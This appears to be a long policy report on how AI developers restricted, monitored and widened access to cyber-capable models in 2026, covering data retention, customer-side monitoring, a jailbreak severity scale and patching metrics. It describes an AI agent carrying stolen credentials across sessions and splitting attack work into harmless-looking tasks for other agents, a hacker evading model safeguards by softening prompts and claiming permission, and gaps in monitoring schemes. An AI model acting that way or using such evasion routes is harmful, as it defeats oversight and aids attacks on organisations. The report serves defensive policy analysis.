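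Under zero retention, a classifier can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent kept stolen credentials between sessions and gave other agents attack tasks that might each have looked harmless alone.

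On June 9, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for models of this class on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits who may read the data. By default, no employee can. If an automated system flags a conversation, a reviewer from a small approved group may open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

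The rule changed little for most customers because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero retention had to give it up to use the new models, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that they can do this in one workspace and leave the others unchanged. A hospital could let its programmers use Fable in one workspace while processing patient records in another with zero retention.

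Amazon Bedrock customers could join the Cyber Verification Program only if they had an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock couldn't support the human review that the program normally requires. Exempt customers were probably allowed to join, even though Anthropic could monitor them least, because they leave no stored conversations to review.

Anthropic lets eligible program members who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a replacement is ready. This exemption weakens Anthropic's argument that retention is necessary. For now, some approved users have its most permissive model with the least monitoring. Anthropic presumably trusts them more, but anyone who stole one of their accounts would also be monitored less.

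### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September and opened as a public beta in November. It works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's outputs go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials.
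3. If they find something, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's own security team investigates.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves Amazon's cloud. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms in the beta, which should give Bedrock customers a way into the verification program. Anthropic's guidance for that program still describes EFS as forthcoming, so a Bedrock customer should check with its account team before relying on it.

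Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Many of these customers told Anthropic that they could accept human review only by their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

Customers who use EFS pay for the storage, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also have to staff the alert queue. Some features stop working under EFS. For example, Anthropic's interface for processing requests in large batches rejects new jobs.

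A more serious weakness is that the alerts go to the customer. This works well if someone has stolen an account or an agent has exceeded its instructions, because the customer wants to know. But a dishonest company could read the alert and continue misusing the model, and so could an insider who runs the security team. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests, but for patterns of misuse that develop over several weeks, Anthropic depends heavily on having approved an honest organisation.

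OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, appears to handle this case better. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the underlying prompts or responses. Customers can hold the data themselves or leave it with OpenAI under keys they control. OpenAI now requires the system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention. A signal with no content may not be enough to prove misuse, but it would give OpenAI a reason to ask questions.

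### Privacy and confidentiality

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal organisations had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR allows companies to store personal data for a limited time if they have a valid reason. A better objection is the practical one that a bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts.

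Security teams' prompts may also describe unpatched flaws, so a month of stored conversations would be useful to an intruder. The April incident showed that outsiders can get in through a supplier.

Storing the data with the customer answers much, but not all, of this. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. EFS therefore creates a log that a thief could steal or a court could demand, even though Anthropic doesn't hold it, and the older arrangement had no such log. CX Today's headline goes too far for the same reason. Anthropic offered an alternative to its 30-day rule, which still applies by default.

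The case for monitoring is strongest for approved cyber users. They chose to apply, and the provider removed safeguards for them on the basis of documents and promises about future conduct. Stored records are the main way to check whether they keep those promises. The case is weaker for a law firm that uses the public Fable model to summarise contracts, because Fable's classifiers still block dangerous work. Anthropic keeps data from both for 30 days by default, but keeping less from customers who still have the standard safeguards would be more proportionate.

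### Rating a bypass

Even if customers are honest and well monitored, someone may find a way around a model's safeguards, and the provider then has to decide how urgent that jailbreak is. After the June suspension, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

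Reviewers score a finding on four measures and add up the scores. Suppose a researcher privately reports a technique that makes a public model reveal one unknown, critical flaw in a widely used file-transfer program. The technique takes months of specialist work to discover, works on the first try and does nothing else.

| Measure | What it asks | Score for the invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 4, the maximum, because the result matches expert work and could do severe harm |
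| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | 0, because it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | High, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | 0, because it is hard to find and the reporter has kept it secret |

The two zeros keep the total down, but the total sets only a minimum level. Reviewers can never rate a finding below that level, though they may rate it higher if the score understates the danger. A new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so, so they might well raise this finding to CJS-3.

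The rating also depends on the date. A year later, when ordinary scanners can detect the same flaw, the capability gain falls to zero. Scoring then stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other measures. The June bypass might also have been rated CJS-0, because other models could match its results.

For the most severe level, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It gave no deadlines for the lower levels.

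Companies have an incentive to grade their own products generously. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the new scale but objects that developers grade reports themselves, often against criteria that the person reporting can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both test AI safeguards, and Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but got only an automated reply.

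Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider Anthropic's reporting program for Fable 5 unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its program for biological and chemical risks is much more secretive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and notify every affected developer. This would help most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because no company has a duty to report it to the others.

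### How users lose access

Approved users can lose access automatically. An Anthropic customer that exceeds its seat limit loses access until it returns to the limit. An individual OpenAI user who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying physical key on the account, can lose Daybreak approval, and correcting the setting doesn't restore it. The person has to verify their identity again and reapply, and approval isn't guaranteed.

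Anthropic also reserves the right to reduce or end a customer's access, at its "sole discretion", when it sees a breach of its policies. Reducing access could mean moving a customer from Red Team Access to Defense Access, which would let the customer's defenders keep working while Anthropic investigated what the testers had done. The guidance doesn't promise notice, a written reason or a hearing.

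A provider needs to be able to act at once when an account seems to be attacking a hospital, but it has less excuse for withholding an explanation afterwards, especially since automated monitoring makes mistakes and a penetration test is supposed to look like an attack. An approved team should keep each client's written permission and a record of what it asked the model to do, so that it can answer quickly if Anthropic questions its work.

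## Deciding when to widen access

Anthropic released a safeguarded version of its Mythos-class models, the tier above Opus, to the public 63 days after it first restricted them. Security teams outside the invited group waited 182 days before they could apply for the version with fewer blocks. Anthropic had not announced either date in April.

Several changes could justify giving the next group access. Safeguards might pass a test, or developers might patch the flaws the model has found. Rivals might start selling the same capability to anyone. The provider might also be waiting for computing capacity or government consent.

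### The order in which access grew

The table counts Anthropic's days from the launch of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's from the start of Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Date (2026) | Step | Day | Condition named | Named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | 0 | | |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations | 56 | New partners' own security | No |
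| June 9 | Fable 5 to the public | 63 | Strong safeguards | Yes, but with no pass mark |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns after its suspension | 85 | Government consent | No |
| August 21 | Mythos 5 scans in Claude Security | 136 | Users get results, not the model | No |
| October 6 | Open application for Mythos 5.1 | 182 | Verification | Yes, but with no date |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2, also by application | 216 | Verification | Yes, on October 6 |
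| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| February 5 | Trusted Access for Cyber begins | 0 | | |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber, in a larger program | 68 | Verified identity | Yes, in February |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber to critical infrastructure defenders | 91 | Safer logins | Yes, a week earlier |
| June 22 | Improved cyber model, and access for security vendors' products | 137 | Vetted vendors | In general terms |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 186 | Ability below "Critical", account controls | In general terms |
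| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers | 273 | Separate approval | In general terms |

Anthropic gave the public a restricted version of the model four months before it let ordinary security teams apply for the fuller version. For example, a water company's programmers could use Fable 5 in June, but its security staff, whose work Fable blocked, had to wait until October unless Anthropic had invited the company. The latest group gained access on November 30, when Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work.

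OpenAI's program grew much faster at first. TestingCatalog reports that the April expansion took it from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026) dates that announcement to April 14, a week after Mythos Preview. But OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-6 Cyber in November to smaller groups, so users approved for one cyber model couldn't assume they would get access to the next.

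### Safeguards that pass a test

On the first day, Anthropic made better safeguards a condition of wider release and planned to try them on an Opus model first. It kept to that order, releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April, nearly eight weeks before Fable 5.

The final decision is harder to follow. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

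Such safeguards take more than a week to build, and Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch. The work must therefore have been nearly finished when the company described it as undone. Perhaps the last test results arrived that week. Anthropic didn't explain what had changed, and outsiders couldn't tell because it had never published a pass mark.

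The test results could have supported either widening access to Fable 5 or waiting. Anthropic reported that outside bug hunters had spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent the model harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. That test used only single messages, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Fable 5 therefore met a standard of "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours", but not one that requires that no expert team get close.

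Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its goal is to make them slow and expensive enough to build that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This is a sensible standard, and a provider could put numbers on it. If a jailbreak takes a skilled team 400 hours to build and stops working two days after its first use, most criminals would not find it worth building. If it takes four hours, they can build another. A provider could commit in advance to a minimum number of hours and have outside testers measure how long a jailbreak takes to build.

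In May, OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying identities, defining approved uses, and monitoring for misuse. It later added such controls, including compulsory physical security keys for individuals, but didn't say how good any of them had to be before access would widen.

OpenAI has a written limit on GPT-5.6-Cyber's ability. It tested the model in August, before release, and rated it "High" but below "Critical". The rating measures the model's ability, so it can't be used to judge whether the checks on users work.

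### Patches, rivals and computing capacity

Neither company required flaws to be patched before widening access, although the head start was supposed to give defenders time to patch them. In June, Anthropic called checking, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck in cybersecurity, and a week later it released Fable 5 based only on the model's safeguards. That was defensible because Fable 5 blocked the search for flaws. A patching requirement is easier to justify when the next group will get the model with fewer blocks.

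A condition that ties wider access to fixing known flaws needs careful wording. Suppose partners find 1,000 serious flaws in the first month and developers fix 600. In the second month, partners find 2,000 more and developers fix 900. Developers are fixing more flaws each month, but the share of known flaws with a fix has fallen from 60% to 50%. A rule based on that share would delay release because partners were finding more flaws. It would be better to count only flaws reported by a fixed date. Even then, one slow software maker could delay release for everyone else, so the rule should require most of the fixes, not all. It should also allow time for customers to install them.

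Once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, a restriction mainly holds back defenders. In June, Anthropic repeated its forecast that rivals would catch up within a year, and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse. It used this to urge defenders to hurry, but did not promise to widen access once rivals caught up. In August, OpenAI justified expanding Daybreak by arguing that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

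A provider should treat a rival's release as a reason to widen access only if anyone can use the rival's model without approval and tests on the same tasks show that the two models are comparable. The improved GPT-5.5-Cyber slightly beat Mythos Preview's published CyberGym score in June, but only vetted users could access it, so its release gave attackers very little.

Computing capacity is the only condition for which Anthropic published a timetable. Anthropic gave API customers full access to Fable 5 on June 9, but it included the model in subscription plans only until June 22 because it expected demand to be high and hard to predict. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity to make the model a standard part of their plans again.

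The government's order interrupted this schedule after three days. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then charged extra. A similar limit applied to some plans in December, though Anthropic doesn't cite capacity as the reason in its guidance. Telling customers that chips are short helps them, because they then know that the limit has nothing to do with their trustworthiness.

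### Government consent

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to expand access "in consultation with the US government". Three days later, that consultation had become a requirement, which Anthropic could not meet on its own.

On June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5 for selected American institutions but kept Fable 5 off the market. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of releasing the technology broadly, even with Anthropic's limits. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Anthropic had judged that good classifiers could make the model safe for the public, but for those few days the government gave more weight to knowing the users.

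Officials were still involved in decisions about widening access in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. The technology site tbreak (2026) reported that those partners were all American at first, and that Anthropic was working with the government to include organisations abroad. In the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also spent 13 days in a preview that the government had requested.

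A provider can't promise when the government will agree to wider access, but it can tell waiting customers that its own checks are complete and that it needs this agreement, so they don't waste time improving applications that were already good enough.

### Giving users results without the model

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had just added 150 organisations in eight weeks, and at that rate reaching 100,000 would take about a century.

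A developer can reach more people by running the model for them and giving them only the results. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, works this way. It used public models such as Opus 4.8 until August 21, when Anthropic switched its scans to Mythos 5. Customers apply suggested fixes in Claude Code, using the models they already have access to, and a person must approve every patch.

The August step was limited. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* notes that Claude Security was still in public beta and open only to Claude Enterprise customers. Volunteers who maintain open-source software rarely have an Enterprise plan. Anthropic set up a fund for them with $35 million in credits, which go to organisations that help maintainers. The fund began with a few large pilot grants.

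Security vendors can also build the model into their own products, an approach OpenAI was the first to take. In June, it launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which let vetted vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI extended the program to both Daybreak tiers in August, with partners including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Customers get help from the partner, which keeps access to the model.

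Besides managed services, in which an approved firm's own staff run the model for clients, Anthropic now accepts applications for what it calls constrained products. Customers use these defensive tools directly but can't steer the model or see its raw output. These products are limited to Defense Access, and the firm must allow data retention.

A hospital with three IT staff could hire a testing firm that runs a managed service. The hospital would send the firm its code and get back a checked report, without passing Anthropic's vetting or learning to supervise an agent.

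This lowers the risk because misuse usually takes a conversation. An attacker asks for an exploit, sees it fail, describes the error and asks again. Most jailbreaks also depend on unusual wording. A tool with a button marked "scan" gives an attacker far less opportunity to do either than a text box does. The provider also has fewer organisations to vet, since one approved vendor may serve thousands of customers.

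Some risk remains because the customer still supplies the code. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it checks ownership, so an attacker might be able to have someone else's program scanned. A suggested patch also shows where the flaw is, so an attacker could give the patch to another model and ask for an exploit. The uploaded files might also contain hidden instructions to the model, like those in malicious web pages that target browser agents. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its task, which should help against hidden instructions but not against a false claim of ownership.

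The arrangement also depends heavily on the vendors. A dishonest vendor employee, or someone who steals an employee's login, can reach the model itself. The first known unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came through a supplier. OpenAI says only that safeguards "can include" identity verification, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. A fixed minimum set of safeguards for every partner would be more reassuring.

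Results-only products also limit defenders, because a security engineer who doubts a finding can't ask Mythos to prove it with an exploit or to look again at one function. That limitation is worth accepting for a small organisation that would otherwise have no access. But these products are a poor substitute for direct use by a professional testing team, so they could not have replaced the October program.

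### How a restricted period goes wrong

The most common mistake is to restrict access without saying what would end the restriction. Anthropic did this in April, and it didn't set a date for reviewing who had access. On June 9, it said it would "soon" expand access to Mythos 5 through a broader program, but security teams waited another 119 days. In August, it changed the timing to "the coming weeks", with Mythos access to follow, and that access came 46 days later. Security teams couldn't plan around either phrase. A team might have put off buying another tool in June because it expected Mythos by July.

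At launch, a provider could promise to open applications once outside testers have spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and developers have fixed 80% of the critical flaws reported in the first 60 days. If either target is still unmet after 120 days, the provider would say which one and set a new date. These numbers are illustrative, and a real provider might need others, but applicants could plan around such targets and critics could check whether they had been met.

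A company can also lift a restriction in response to a competitor. There is no proof that this happened in 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had reasons to hurry. teiss, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the public release of Fable 5 could help Anthropic keep its momentum as the two companies raced to go public. GPT-5.4-Cyber came out a week after Mythos Preview and also looks like a response, though OpenAI may well have trained the model before it knew Anthropic's plans.

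Competition is a reasonable ground for reviewing a restriction, since a rival's open release may have made the restriction pointless. But a rival's launch doesn't improve the provider's own safeguards. The provider should decide in advance which safeguards it would require even if every competitor had already released their models, because this will be much harder to decide in the week of a rival's launch.

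Finally, a preview can close before its users have a replacement, as a developer using computer-use-preview on Azure feared. Even when a successor exists, preview users may not be allowed to use it. OpenAI will close gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on February 1, 2027, 88 days after announcing the date, and its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Customers who aren't approved will have to move to GPT-5.6-Cyber or a general model and test their work again.

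Anthropic handled the change from Mythos Preview better. It let everyone who had the preview upgrade to Mythos 5, at less than half the price, and kept the old model running. When the government's order ended their access to Mythos 5 three days later, some of those users could go back to the preview and continue working.

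## Measuring what the restricted period achieved

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. In August 2026, Anthropic said the restriction had given defenders "a window of time" to do this. Whether it made anyone safer depends on how many flaws they fixed, how long the window lasted, and how much the delay harmed people without access.

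Finding a software flaw protects users only if the flaw is real, someone reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. Even then, the patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. Anthropic publishes figures for flaws confirmed, reported and patched, but not for patches installed. Nobody can directly observe whether an attacker would have used a flaw if it hadn't been patched.

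### What the model found

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days of the April launch and published one after 45 days. By then, according to Anthropic, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer.

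Outsiders can't check most of these totals yet. Anthropic gives more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202.

| Result of the review | Number | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
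| Real, but less severe than the model estimated | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The first two rows add up to 1,587 real flaws, or 90.6%. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated its severity.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. Their rate might be lower if reviewers started with the clearest reports. If reviewers confirmed only 40% of the remainder, the total would be about 2,870. The rates are even less informative about the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, since the sample contained none of them.

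Later reviews suggested that the models' findings were usually accurate. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings as real flaws on November 2. That figure covers all severities and models. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how useful the reports were.

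### How many flaws were patched

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) posted the May totals to an open-source security mailing list. The table compares them with the November totals.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
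| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At their current rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals.

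In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the low patch rate, calling the data "fishy" and criticising Anthropic for withholding the details (Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

The first explanation no longer holds. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still be unpatched in November, more than five months later. Unannounced fixes would make the true share lower, but Anthropic scans for those and counts the ones it finds.

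There is also a backlog at an earlier stage, before flaws are reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that review. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has left many confirmed bugs unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It therefore holds a long list of flaws that maintainers don't know about, and that list would be very valuable to a thief.

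In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers everything on its list. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that many findings might not survive review. Since that estimate, the list has grown by almost 15,000 findings, while the number of reports has grown by only about 3,500.

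A comparison with Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, suggests that the shortage of people to fix flaws matters more than the choice of model. In the scanner's first three weeks, customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The severity of those 2,100 flaws is unknown, so the two programs' totals aren't directly comparable.

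### The Firefox result

Firefox is the best-documented success. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes how Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including bugs found by other means, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

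Some people doubted the total of 271 because the official advisory credited Claude with only three catalogued flaws. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* took this as a sign that many of the bugs were minor. Mozilla explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff under a few catalogue entries, one of which covered 154 bugs. It rated two thirds of the 271 as high severity.

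Mozilla bases a high rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. A real attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection, so a bug with a high rating may not be enough on its own to take over a computer.

It is harder to tell how much of this success required a restricted model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in February, so Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many. But Mozilla changed its method between the two counts by building a system that assigns a model to one file at a time, has it write a test that triggers the suspected bug, and discards any bug that can't be reproduced. Mozilla first ran this system with Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws. It credits its progress to both better models and better techniques. Separating their effects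 would require running both models through the same system on the same version of Firefox.

More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, a number few open-source projects could match. Mozilla had also already redesigned the code that made one known way of escaping the browser's sandbox possible, so the model's repeated attempts to use it failed. A redesign like that protects users from flaws nobody has found yet, and it doesn't require access to any particular model.

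### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was very short. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten.

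AISI also gives models shorter tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Six of these would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth every time after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. Both models were close to the maximum score, so the test can't show how much their abilities differed.

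AISI dates both models to April 2026, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted weeks at most. The short lead didn't immediately help attackers, because GPT-5.5's standard safeguards were designed to block requests for exploits, but it meant Anthropic no longer controlled the pace of release alone.

Some researchers argued that there had never been much of a lead. One was Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that competes with Anthropic in AI bug-finding. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he cut out the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One open model reconstructed the whole attack, but another classified the code as safe.

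This test measures whether a model can recognise a flaw when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code. Mythos Preview had to find that code among thousands of files. Fort acknowledges the difference and argues that a well-built search system can find the right code for the model.

False alarms turned out to be a bigger problem. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model with that error rate that caught all ten flaws would also raise about 6,660 false alarms. The real number might be lower, because the repaired code was probably a harder case than average, but someone would still have to sort through the alarms.

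Vidoc, another security company, tested larger public models with an open-source coding agent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it each time. Both studies suggest that defenders without Mythos could already find serious flaws, but neither shows that public models could match Mythos at building exploits, which was Anthropic's main concern.

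The length of the lead depends most on open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once people have copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

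Opus 4.6 could hardly write a Firefox exploit, so GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August, slightly above the 83% that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview four months earlier. However, CyberGym is weak evidence of how well a model can build exploits.

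Epoch AI's October 16 estimate in *Open-weight models* uses a broader measure, an index of cyber ability. It puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the gap stays the same, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear in October or November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, since open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

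The restriction gave defenders at least four months before an open model matched Mythos Preview on one test, and probably more than six before one matched it on harder work. This is consistent with Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months. It is also much longer than the two weeks that a high- or critical-severity flaw takes to patch on average, by Anthropic's count. That was enough time for a company like Mozilla, but much too little for most volunteers. Almost seven months after the launch, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

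Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access during that time. Fixing one serious flaw takes about two weeks on average, so the delay left little time for anyone to install the fix.

### What attackers used in 2026

Attackers used AI agents in 2026, but the clearest public case involved older models that anyone could pay to use. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps by looking for weak points, writing exploit code and collecting data.

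The safeguards barely slowed the user down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. After each flag, he toned down the wording and said he had permission to test the target.

Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should improve the security of their systems instead. The case shows that routine hacking doesn't need a restricted model. It is weaker evidence that restricting a stronger model is pointless, because someone who needed this much help might have done far more damage with a model that could reliably write new exploits. The attacker also used commercial services rather than open-weight models, and the owners of those services could have checked who he was.

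Hackers on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easily they could jailbreak the open model GLM-5.2, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). They may not have needed a jailbreak, because the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI estimated that one attempt at its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

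Forum posts are evidence of interest, not of attacks, and neither they nor the Addis Ababa case involved a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The lack of a known attack using such a model isn't very reassuring. Researchers could describe the Addis Ababa hacker's methods only because they obtained a copy of his working files from a hacked computer he was using. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the same computer, and a more careful attacker would leave much less evidence of which model he used.

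AI models can now build exploits from security patches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model turned eight of them into working exploits without help. It did the same with eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built one-click exploits from Firefox fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

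By October, anyone with a copy of an open model could do part of what had worried Anthropic in April. This also makes the patch counts harder to interpret, because a program could report many patches while users who hadn't installed them were in more danger than before.

### What the restriction cost

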